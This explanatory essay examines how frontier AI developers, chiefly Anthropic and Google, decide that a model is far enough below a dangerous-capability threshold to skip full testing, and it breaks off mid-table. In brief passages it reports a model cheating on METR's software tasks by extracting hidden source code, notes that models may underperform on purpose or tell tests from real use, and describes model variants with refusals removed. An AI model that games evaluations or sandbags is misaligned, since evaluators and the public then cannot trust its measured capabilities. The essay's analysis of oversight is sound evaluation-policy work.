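# Developer discretion in declaring that a frontier AI model is not near a safety threshold

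## What a developer claims when it says a model is not near a threshold

A frontier safety framework is a document describing how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, and what protections it will add if it finds them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Most of these practices remain voluntary, though the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

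Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Crossing a threshold has practical consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar plan: identify the dangerous levels, watch for models that reach them, and prepare the protections beforehand. All of this concerns what a model can do, which is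 only an indirect proxy for risk, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges. (The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers.)

A developer therefore has to work out which side of each threshold a new model falls on. It seldom runs every test on every model. Often it makes a not-near declaration, deciding that the model is far enough below a threshold that it can skip or shorten the testing, or leave its safeguards as they are.

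### Screening and full assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how its members test models, using methods that differ greatly in the time and work they require. The least demanding, called a screening assessment, compares the new model's scores on standard benchmarks with those of a reference model, an earlier model the developer has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model the developer judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is safe too. The tests are mostly automated, and the comparison takes days.

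In a full assessment, experts identify the skills that attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model can supply them. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the model, or longer if the first findings look worrying. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack. Novices carry out harmless versions of the steps in making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum describes these trials as extremely resource intensive and doubts that running one for every model is feasible or even informative.

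Developers also release models in quick succession. Anthropic (2026) lists nine Claude models released between June and October 2026, built on seven distinct underlying models. A single team that gave each of the seven two weeks of expert testing would spend fourteen weeks of those five months on it, before running any human trials. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards that accompanies the model, on 3 September. It followed this with an update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October, an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several more from the same autumn, for image, voice and specialist models.

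### Five judgment calls

A declaration that a model is not near a threshold depends on whether the framework covers the model, whether the model differs enough from the reference model, which version the testers receive, how long they have to test it, and what evidence counts as ruling the threshold out. In most frameworks, the developer makes all five decisions itself.

Before any testing, a developer decides which models to assess. Some developers skip models trained with less than a set amount of computation, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained on biological sequences. Others look at general ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records, for example, that Microsoft first checks its most advanced models on benchmarks for reasoning, software engineering and other skills that it regards as precursors of dangerous ones. According to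 the Frontier Model Forum, models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on such measures typically get no further assessment, and the early screen serves as the evidence of low risk. A developer also has to decide whether a release is a new model or a revision of an old one.

A developer must then determine how far each covered model has moved from the reference model, and it can use a fixed rule to do so. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models trail the leaders, starts with benchmarks that are easy to run. Once a model exceeds preset scores, the template requires a full assessment, and another whenever effective compute has grown fourfold or six months have passed. (Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms.) Anthropic's and Google's rules leave more to judgment. The usual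 argument for judgment is that far below a threshold a modest gain in scores does not matter, because even a large measurement error would not put the model close to it. This argument holds if the developer knows the distance to the threshold, but a screen measures that distance badly. Benchmarks also miss some changes, so a model that gains a new ability, such as operating a computer, may deserve expert attention even when its scores have fallen.

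Testers may not examine the same checkpoint, or version of the model saved during training, that customers get. Some developers have explored testing a nearby checkpoint and then using automated measures to confirm that later changes stayed small, but the Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that these techniques were not yet reliable. Test results also depend on safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer. Testers therefore ask for a version with the refusals removed when they want to measure ability, but need the refusals left in when they want to measure safeguards. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, found that an early variant of OpenAI's model, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant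 that refused every request, so neither variant's result accurately described the other.

The same report gives a rare dated record of how long outside testers had. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated launch candidates on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Testers need time for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A short test finds only what testers can draw out in the time they have. Users continue elicitation after release, so abilities that nobody could reach at launch may become accessible months later.

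The last part of the claim is the standard of proof. METR's template calls for evidence that the model fails tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make, including retraining it for harm. The template also allows a developer to argue from a comparison with a model that has already been through the process. Even a well-designed test can be inconclusive. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may lack the ability, refuse to show it, or underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models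 to tell a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence than it was.

### Three different claims

The strongest claim a developer can make is that it tested the model and found it below the threshold. Anthropic makes this claim for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The model scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, while Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff to score 85%. Experts who tested the model on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts. Because the claim rests on test results, critics can object to specifics such as the 85% line or the choice of experts.

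When a developer says it did not need to test a model, it is relying on inference from another model. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological ability, without human experts or participants, because the model was "not at the frontier". It then reasoned that since several stronger models fall below the threshold for new weapons, Haiku does too. Anthropic reached its finding on AI research for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a similar way. Sonnet scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general capability, slightly below Opus 5.5 at 169.12, so Anthropic applied its finding for Opus to Sonnet. This is reasonable if the models rank in the same order on every dangerous skill. They mostly do, but on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku beat both Opus 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic adds that Haiku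 struggled to use those predictions. If the assessment of Opus 5.5 on AI research was wrong, the conclusions for Sonnet and Haiku also lose their support.

A developer may instead say "we cannot rule it out, so we treat it as above". Anthropic does this for known chemical and biological weapons. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold, so it applies the matching safeguards anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did the same in 2025, after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The safeguards then no longer depend on an exact measurement. Skipping the human trials on Haiku therefore mattered little for known weapons, because Anthropic was going to apply the protections regardless. A company can even act on early signs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 2026, OpenAI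 disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and described stronger monitoring and security.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that the lab was "unable to rule out" a zone of higher biological and chemical risk for most of the models it examined, and that further claims would require in-depth assessment. This means the assessment is unfinished, and it does not by itself commit anyone to a safeguard.

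Public statements can easily blur these claims, because a developer can say a model "does not reach the threshold" whether it tested the model or inferred the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's November 2026 determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Readers have to check the evaluations in the system card to learn what kind of evidence supports the claim about Sol.

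### What a negative screen is worth: an invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of new models are above a threshold, and that a screen catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the models below it. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are above the threshold, and the screen misses 10 of them. It correctly clears 855 of the other 950. So 865 models pass, and a model that passes still has about a 1.2% chance (10 in 865) of being above the threshold.

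| Chance the model is above, before screening | Share of dangerous models the screen catches | Chance it is above after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | about 1.2% |
| 5% | 50% | about 2.8% |
| 20% | 80% | about 5.3% |

The assumed false-alarm rate is 10% in all three rows, and in each case the developer could truthfully announce that the model had passed its screen. But the remaining risk is more than four times as high in the last row as in the first.

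The developer chooses or estimates every input. The starting probability comes from its own expectations about the training run. The catch rate is hard to know, since measuring it properly would require models already known to be dangerous. The false alarm rate depends on the cut-off score the developer sets for full testing. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones for full testing. Developers rarely publish any of these figures. Anthropic's public summary for Haiku 5.5, for example, gives comparisons and conclusions but no estimate of how often its automated tests would miss a model that was over the threshold. Even with all the figures, someone would still have to judge whether 1.2% is low enough when the harm is a biological attack.

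### The case for discretion

In the first row, the screen also flags 135 models, of which 95 are harmless, so seven in ten of the full assessments that follow would go to models that did not need one. Few experts can judge a model's advice on virology, and assessing weak models leaves them less time for the strongest. A rigid trigger can make this worse by requiring a full assessment of a small model merely because six months have passed.

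Developers must also interpret the thresholds themselves, which use phrases like "significantly help" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that no benchmark score matches exactly. Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still developing. Tests also become outdated. METR's template suggests, as an example, cut-offs below the best scores of early 2024, and a company that still used them would now be sending almost every model it built for full assessment. Once the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, and a trigger tied to that benchmark stops working.

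Discretion can also lead to more testing. A rule based on training computation may not cover a model that became much better through refinement after its main training, and Bengio and colleagues find that a growing share of progress comes from such refinement. A developer with discretion can test that model anyway. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may err towards testing too many models, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

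These are good reasons for letting somebody exercise judgment, but much weaker reasons for leaving it to the developer alone, because the developer pays for the testing and loses time if the results are unfavourable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests separating the staff who run the tests from those who decide on release, though both groups would still be inside the company. Under METR's template, the developer submits its full assessment to an internal committee and an outside organisation, which make the final decision about what the evidence rules out.

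## Anthropic's rule for when a new model needs a full assessment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since rewritten it twice. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default for the company's early models, ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model, and ASL-4 was meant for even more dangerous models. A model could stay at its level only while it remained far enough below the capability thresholds for the next one, so Anthropic needed a rule for when to check. Early versions of the rule used fixed numbers, but since 2026 it has depended on whether the company considers a model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones.

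### Three months and a sixfold margin

Version 1 called for evaluations every three months. It also set a safety buffer, under which the tests should leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute between the model tested and the threshold. Anthropic admitted at the time that the scheme involved "building the airplane while flying it", because the company would have to act on parts of the policy before it could specify the rest.

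In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an amendment. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions. The company judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

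The weak elicitation probably mattered more than the three-day delay, because weak elicitation can make a model look further from the threshold than it is. Still, Anthropic could report the delay only because its policy set a deadline.

Version 2.0 took effect the same month. It lengthened the interval for accumulated improvements from three months to six and dropped the buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods, and the science of evaluations was not mature enough for Anthropic to determine the buffer's size with confidence. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how further training and research would change a model's results.

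The first reason is persuasive because few experts can do this testing. The second is weaker, because uncertainty about the right margin is also a reason to keep a generous one. A model that passed with a sixfold margin could grow fourfold, the point at which version 2 calls for another full assessment, and still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach the threshold. Without the buffer, the rule no longer set how much room a model should have left at that point. But if a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 protections were ready.

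### The procedure in version 2.2

Version 2.2, in effect from May 2025, began with a "preliminary assessment", Anthropic's name for a screening assessment. Staff asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. On automated tests in risk-relevant domains, the model showed a gain equivalent to 4x or more in effective compute.
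2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it had no better measure.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing. If it met either, Anthropic aimed to complete a full assessment and reach a decision within about a month. Staff had to map the likely routes to harm, show by testing that the model lacked the necessary skills, try to draw those skills out with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how results might change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether there was a good enough case that the model had not crossed the threshold. If there was not, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it. Before deployment, the two officials shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term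 Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

The officer could also order a full assessment of a model that met neither condition, but no clause allowed the officer to waive an assessment that the conditions required. The officer did, however, make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, and where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company followed the officer's or the chief executive's reading. This power to interpret the policy mattered because the 4x condition was less precise than it looked.

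### Measuring a fourfold gain

If a developer doubles the computation it uses for training and also finds methods that get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute rises 4x. The new model should perform like one trained the old way with four times the computation. To measure effective compute, the developer uses test results to estimate how performance rises with computation under the old method, then finds how much computation that method would have needed to match the new model.

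Someone has to choose the tests. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but the policy did not set the weights. For example, a hypothetical model might show a gain worth 8x in biology and 1.5x in coding. If the two are averaged on a logarithmic scale with equal weights, the combined gain is about 3.5x, and the model needs no full assessment. If biology gets two-thirds of the weight, the combined gain is about 4.6x, and the model needs one.

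The company also planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large datasets. The six-month condition was meant to catch gains from later refinement, though the interval stayed the same however fast progress was. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept with "another metric in a similar spirit". It did not explain how it would set a threshold on the new metric equivalent to the 4x one.

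### How gradual drift can escape a trigger

The choice of reference model matters as much as the number. Suppose Anthropic fully assesses model A and then releases four more models, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The releases come fast enough that the six-month condition never applies.

| Release | Gain over its predecessor | Gain over the last fully assessed model | Full assessment under version 2.2? |
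|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.5x | 2.5x (over A) | No |
| C | 2.5x | 6.25x (over A) | Yes |
| D | 2.5x | 2.5x (over C) | No |
| E | 2.5x | 6.25x (over C) | Yes |

Under version 2.2, Anthropic compared each model with the last fully assessed one, so C and E would get full assessments. If Anthropic instead compared each release only with its predecessor, none would reach 4x, even though E has about 39 times A's effective compute.

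Version 2.2 therefore prevented this kind of drift, but staff could still catch a large jump late. If they checked only finished models, they would see a gain of 2.5x at B and then 6.25x at C. If A had passed with exactly the old sixfold margin, C would already be over the threshold when its full assessment began.

### A release below the trigger

Anthropic applied the rule in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, which it had released that May after a full assessment. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new model met neither condition relative to Opus 4, so the policy did not require new evaluations. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests but left out trials with human participants and expert probing for dangerous abilities, and did not arrange new pre-release tests with government partners.

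Opus 4.1's scores differed little from Opus 4's. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, with a margin of error of 0.09. On one long virology task, the new model did slightly worse, at 0.67 against 0.72. It solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard software problems, up from 16.6 but still below Anthropic's 50% threshold. It also solved 18 of 35 cybersecurity challenges, up from 16.

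These results support Anthropic's description of the model as an incremental improvement. Readers can count the months from May to August, but they cannot check the 4x condition because Anthropic published no effective compute figure. From the addendum alone, they could not tell a gain of 1.3x from one of 3.9x. The longer interval may also have mattered, because under version 1's three-month rule Opus 4.1 would have been at or close to needing new evaluations on time alone. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, pointed out that the later rule had made the testing optional. As with Haiku 5.5, precautionary safeguards lowered the stakes. Anthropic already applied ASL-3 to both models, so the remaining question was whether Opus 4.1 had come near the ASL-4 thresholds.

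### Version 3 and the Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the preliminary assessment, the 4x condition and the six-month condition. Anthropic instead committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to its system cards.

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released to the public, along with internal models that it judges could pose significantly greater risks. For each type of threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also review decisions to use powerful models internally between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out part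 of this as a chain of numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in capabilities as models grow.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then share it with the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The policy requires external review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review.

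Because Risk Reports follow a calendar, Anthropic needed a separate rule for models released between them. Under version 3.0, when the company determined that a new public model was "significantly more capable" than any model in the latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the analysis. The policy set no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable". Anthropic revised the rule in May. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document.

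This revision makes drift possible again. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would compare both B and C with the models in the last Risk Report, so C would show a gain of 6.25x over A. Under version 3.4, B can serve as the reference model once its system card discusses B's risks, and C is only 2.5x ahead of B. Drift can last only until the next Risk Report, which has to cover every public model, and it does little harm if each system card contains a thorough analysis. But the rule requires only that the earlier analysis be public, and a system card can rely on automated tests and inference, as the one for Opus 4.1 largely did.

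Version 3.4 also allows a Risk Report to cover only the period up to a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after one coverage date might therefore not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, and until then it would have only its system card. The first report came out in February 2026. The second came out in mid-August, near the end of the permitted interval, and had a coverage date of 15 July. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while".

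The reports can still reveal uncomfortable facts. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) described a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August, and noted that the company had also downgraded one of its own verdicts from February. Publication also lets outsiders challenge the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding on automated AI research.

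Anthropic has continued to test individual releases and compare them with other models. It evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 under version 3 and concluded in the system card that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Such a comparison can miss a weaker model's strength in a single skill, as Haiku 5.5's RNA results showed.

### Objections and replies

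In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic removed the effective compute checkpoints and that no check is required before a model's release. He also considers three to six months a long time between reports when new models arrive every two months, though he softened this complaint on learning that the company would update its analysis between reports for significantly more capable models. His main objection remained that Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety and then decides itself whether the argument is strong. He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is strong enough.

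Williams and Freund also argue, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They were also concerned that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On balance, they came to see the change more favourably. They note that the old commitment already had an escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful, and they would rather Anthropic be candid about its constraints than make promises it would not keep. They also value the new information about internal models.

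Anthropic's main defence is that one company cannot control the overall risk. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report a second argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also sees an advantage in a Risk Report being unable to block a release, because its writers then have less reason to hold back.

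The argument about incentives is serious, but it concerns what happens after a model crosses a threshold. The 4x and six-month conditions only determined when Anthropic had to assess a model, which took some weeks of expert time. The company could have removed the automatic penalties and kept the numerical triggers for testing. A regular report on every public model partly replaces those triggers by ensuring that no such model goes unexamined indefinitely, but it does not ensure a full assessment before release.

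Critics also object to changes in the thresholds. In May 2026, version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model would cross it by giving significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now the model must be able to substitute for the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and the change "another weakening" of the policy. If he is right, a model can end up further from the threshold even though its capabilities haven't changed.

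Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It recommends that the industry have third parties decide which developers must provide a risk analysis and whether that analysis is adequate. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether Anthropic's own analysis is adequate.

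## Google's test for whether an updated model must be reassessed

Google, like Anthropic, once planned to retest its models at fixed intervals and now relies more on judgment. Its current rule is in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026. The framework has two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could contribute to severe harm if Google added no protections. A model at a Tracked Capability Level, a category added in version 3.1, could contribute to significant but not severe harm.

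### When a later version needs a full assessment

Google carries out a full assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It fully assesses a later version only if two things are true:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes the increase could materially undermine its earlier justification for accepting the model's risks.

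Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, either of two conditions was enough. Google requires both, and one of them depends on what Google believes.

Asking whether a gain matters is reasonable, since a model that has become much better at transcribing speech is probably no closer to helping someone build a weapon. But to answer, staff need to know roughly how close the improved model is to a threshold, which a full assessment is meant to determine. Google's own example of a gain that would matter is a version reaching a critical level that the previous version had not reached. The word "could" makes the question a little easier to answer, since Google only has to think such a gain is possible.

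The rule also doesn't cover models that haven't improved. If outside researchers find a much better way to draw out an existing model's abilities, the original justification becomes weaker, but the rule doesn't call for a new assessment because there is no new version with a material gain. Google says it reviews external evaluations and monitors its models after release "as appropriate", which may catch such a case.

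Because the test joins its two conditions with "and", it can miss updated models that need a full assessment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an updated model has crossed a critical level. Staff have a 90% chance of recognising that its performance has risen materially and an 80% chance of judging that the rise could undermine the old justification. If these judgments are independent, the model gets a full assessment 72% of the time. If either judgment were enough, it would get one 98% of the time, though Google would also fully assess many more harmless updates.

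Before applying the reassessment test, Google has to decide whether it has a new model or a later version of an existing one. It treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A model can therefore improve a great deal through later refinement and still count as an update. Google compares each update with the last checkpoint that was fully assessed, which limits gradual drift between releases.

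### What Google looks at first

Google calls its screening assessment a "material capability change assessment". It typically runs one after finishing a round of post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training. Staff consider the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of Google's "early warning evaluations", which measure dangerous abilities directly.

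This evidence is easy to gather, and sometimes it is enough. Most people would probably think it excessive to have virologists spend two weeks questioning a transcription service, for example. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (August 2026), from Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, used this evidence for three speech models built on Gemini 3 Pro, part of Google's main family of AI models. It concluded that none of the three had gained relevant abilities over two more capable models that Google DeepMind had already assessed.

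The same evidence is weaker for a general-purpose model, because later training may have changed skills that general benchmarks do not cover. The lighter early warning tests would help, but the framework makes them optional.

### The exemption for trusted testers

Google may skip the full assessment for a "low-risk external deployment", such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. The "appropriate governance function" inside the company must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level.

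Outside experts need access to a model to help assess it, so requiring a finished assessment before anyone outside Google could use the model would be self-defeating. Under the exemption, Google also makes a cautious assumption about the model's abilities and considers whether the limits on access are enough. But Google's glossary describes these deployments only as small-scale, private releases to particular groups or organisations. It sets no maximum number of users and no deadline for the full assessment. An organisation may have many employees, and a trusted tester can lose control of an account.

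A restricted release can also involve a model with unusually strong abilities in a dangerous field. In September 2026, Google limited Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to trusted testers and governments, according to The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026). A company might want the exemption for this kind of release, and the framework does not require Google to disclose when it uses the exemption.

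The framework also does not identify who decides. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the new version for making it easier to understand when and how Google reassesses updated models. But the reviewer found the governance section thin, with nothing on who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but it does not commit to when it will do so or what it will show them.

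### Raising the alert threshold

For each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold, a warning level that a model should reach before the critical level. Google may base this threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If Google decides that the risks are acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

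If every new model reaches the alert threshold, the threshold is too low to show which models deserve attention. Google can make it useful again by raising it closer to the level of real danger. It can also lower the threshold if progress is so fast that the safety buffer has become too small.

Raising the threshold shrinks the buffer, though. Take an invented scale on which the critical level is 100, the alert threshold is 80, and models gain at most 15 points between full assessments. A model that scores 79 triggers no alert, but its successor can reach only 94. Now suppose a model scores 84, Google judges it still distant from the critical level, and the threshold goes up to 90. The next model could score 89 without triggering an alert, and the one after that could reach 104.

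Google describes alert thresholds as only "marginally" earlier than critical levels. If a model reaches an alert threshold but is still far from the critical level, either the threshold was set in the wrong place or the new judgment is wrong. To tell which, outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the test results, and Google has not committed to publishing them.

### The 2024 version and its critics

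In version 1.0, from May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Like the first version of Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 included a sixfold safety buffer, so a model that did not set off the early warning tests should not reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This argument depended on Google correctly estimating the distance to the critical level, but an outsider could at least follow it and ask whether a test was late.

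Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the framework often used the word "aim" and never "commit". He thought the details of the testing plan seemed reasonable, but objected that Google had not said what protections would follow from a given result, had no outside accountability, and had not promised to publish results or even announce when a model reached a threshold. A DeepMind staff member replied that the company was already running such tests on its models, but preferred to try the framework out before committing to it because the science was at an early stage. The staff member added that the three-month interval was also meant to apply after release, which the framework had not made clear.

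Version 3.1 addresses part of this criticism. Google now says it conducts a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release, whereas in 2024 it only aimed to test periodically. But it no longer gives an interval. As recently as February 2026, Google said it tested "at a fixed cadence" and whenever it detected a significant jump in capability. The alert threshold still depends on the time between assessments, because it is meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full one. Nobody outside Google can work out how large the buffer should be without knowing when that assessment will happen.

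### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even a thorough assessment is of little use to outsiders until they can read it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing. Google had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and be transparent about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said, as they had a week earlier, that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

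Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", including one soon. On 28 April, more than a month after the model's release, Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. According to TIME, it described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. The introduction to the card dated 9 May no longer included the promise of regular reports.

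That August, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and with outside experts including the companies Apollo Research and Dreadnode. But it had not given the institute access before the release.

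Whether Google broke its pledge depends partly on how one reads it, because a promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities does not necessarily mean reporting on release day. If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time and only published the results late. But for over a month, the public was using a model whose detailed safety results only Google could check. If those results had been worrying, the documents would have come too late for anyone outside Google to object to the release.

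The dispute also drew attention to how Google planned to report on later versions. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert worried that Google might therefore not publish separate results for versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

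### How Google applied the test in 2026

Google's reference model for most of 2026 was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google fully assessed the model in February, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it stayed below the alert thresholds in every other domain. Google published only a short summary for each domain. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complained that the company had run the tests but given few details. The same lack of detail affects the safety case for any later model that relies on these results.

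The first model to rely on them was easy to justify. In March, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) reasoned that this small, inexpensive model was less capable than 3.1 Pro and so was also unlikely to reach a critical level. By July, that argument was harder to make. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) relied on 3.1 Pro too, but the new model beat 3.1 Pro on every capability benchmark the card listed. These are some of the scores:

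| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Long software engineering tasks (DeepSWE) | 12% | 49% |
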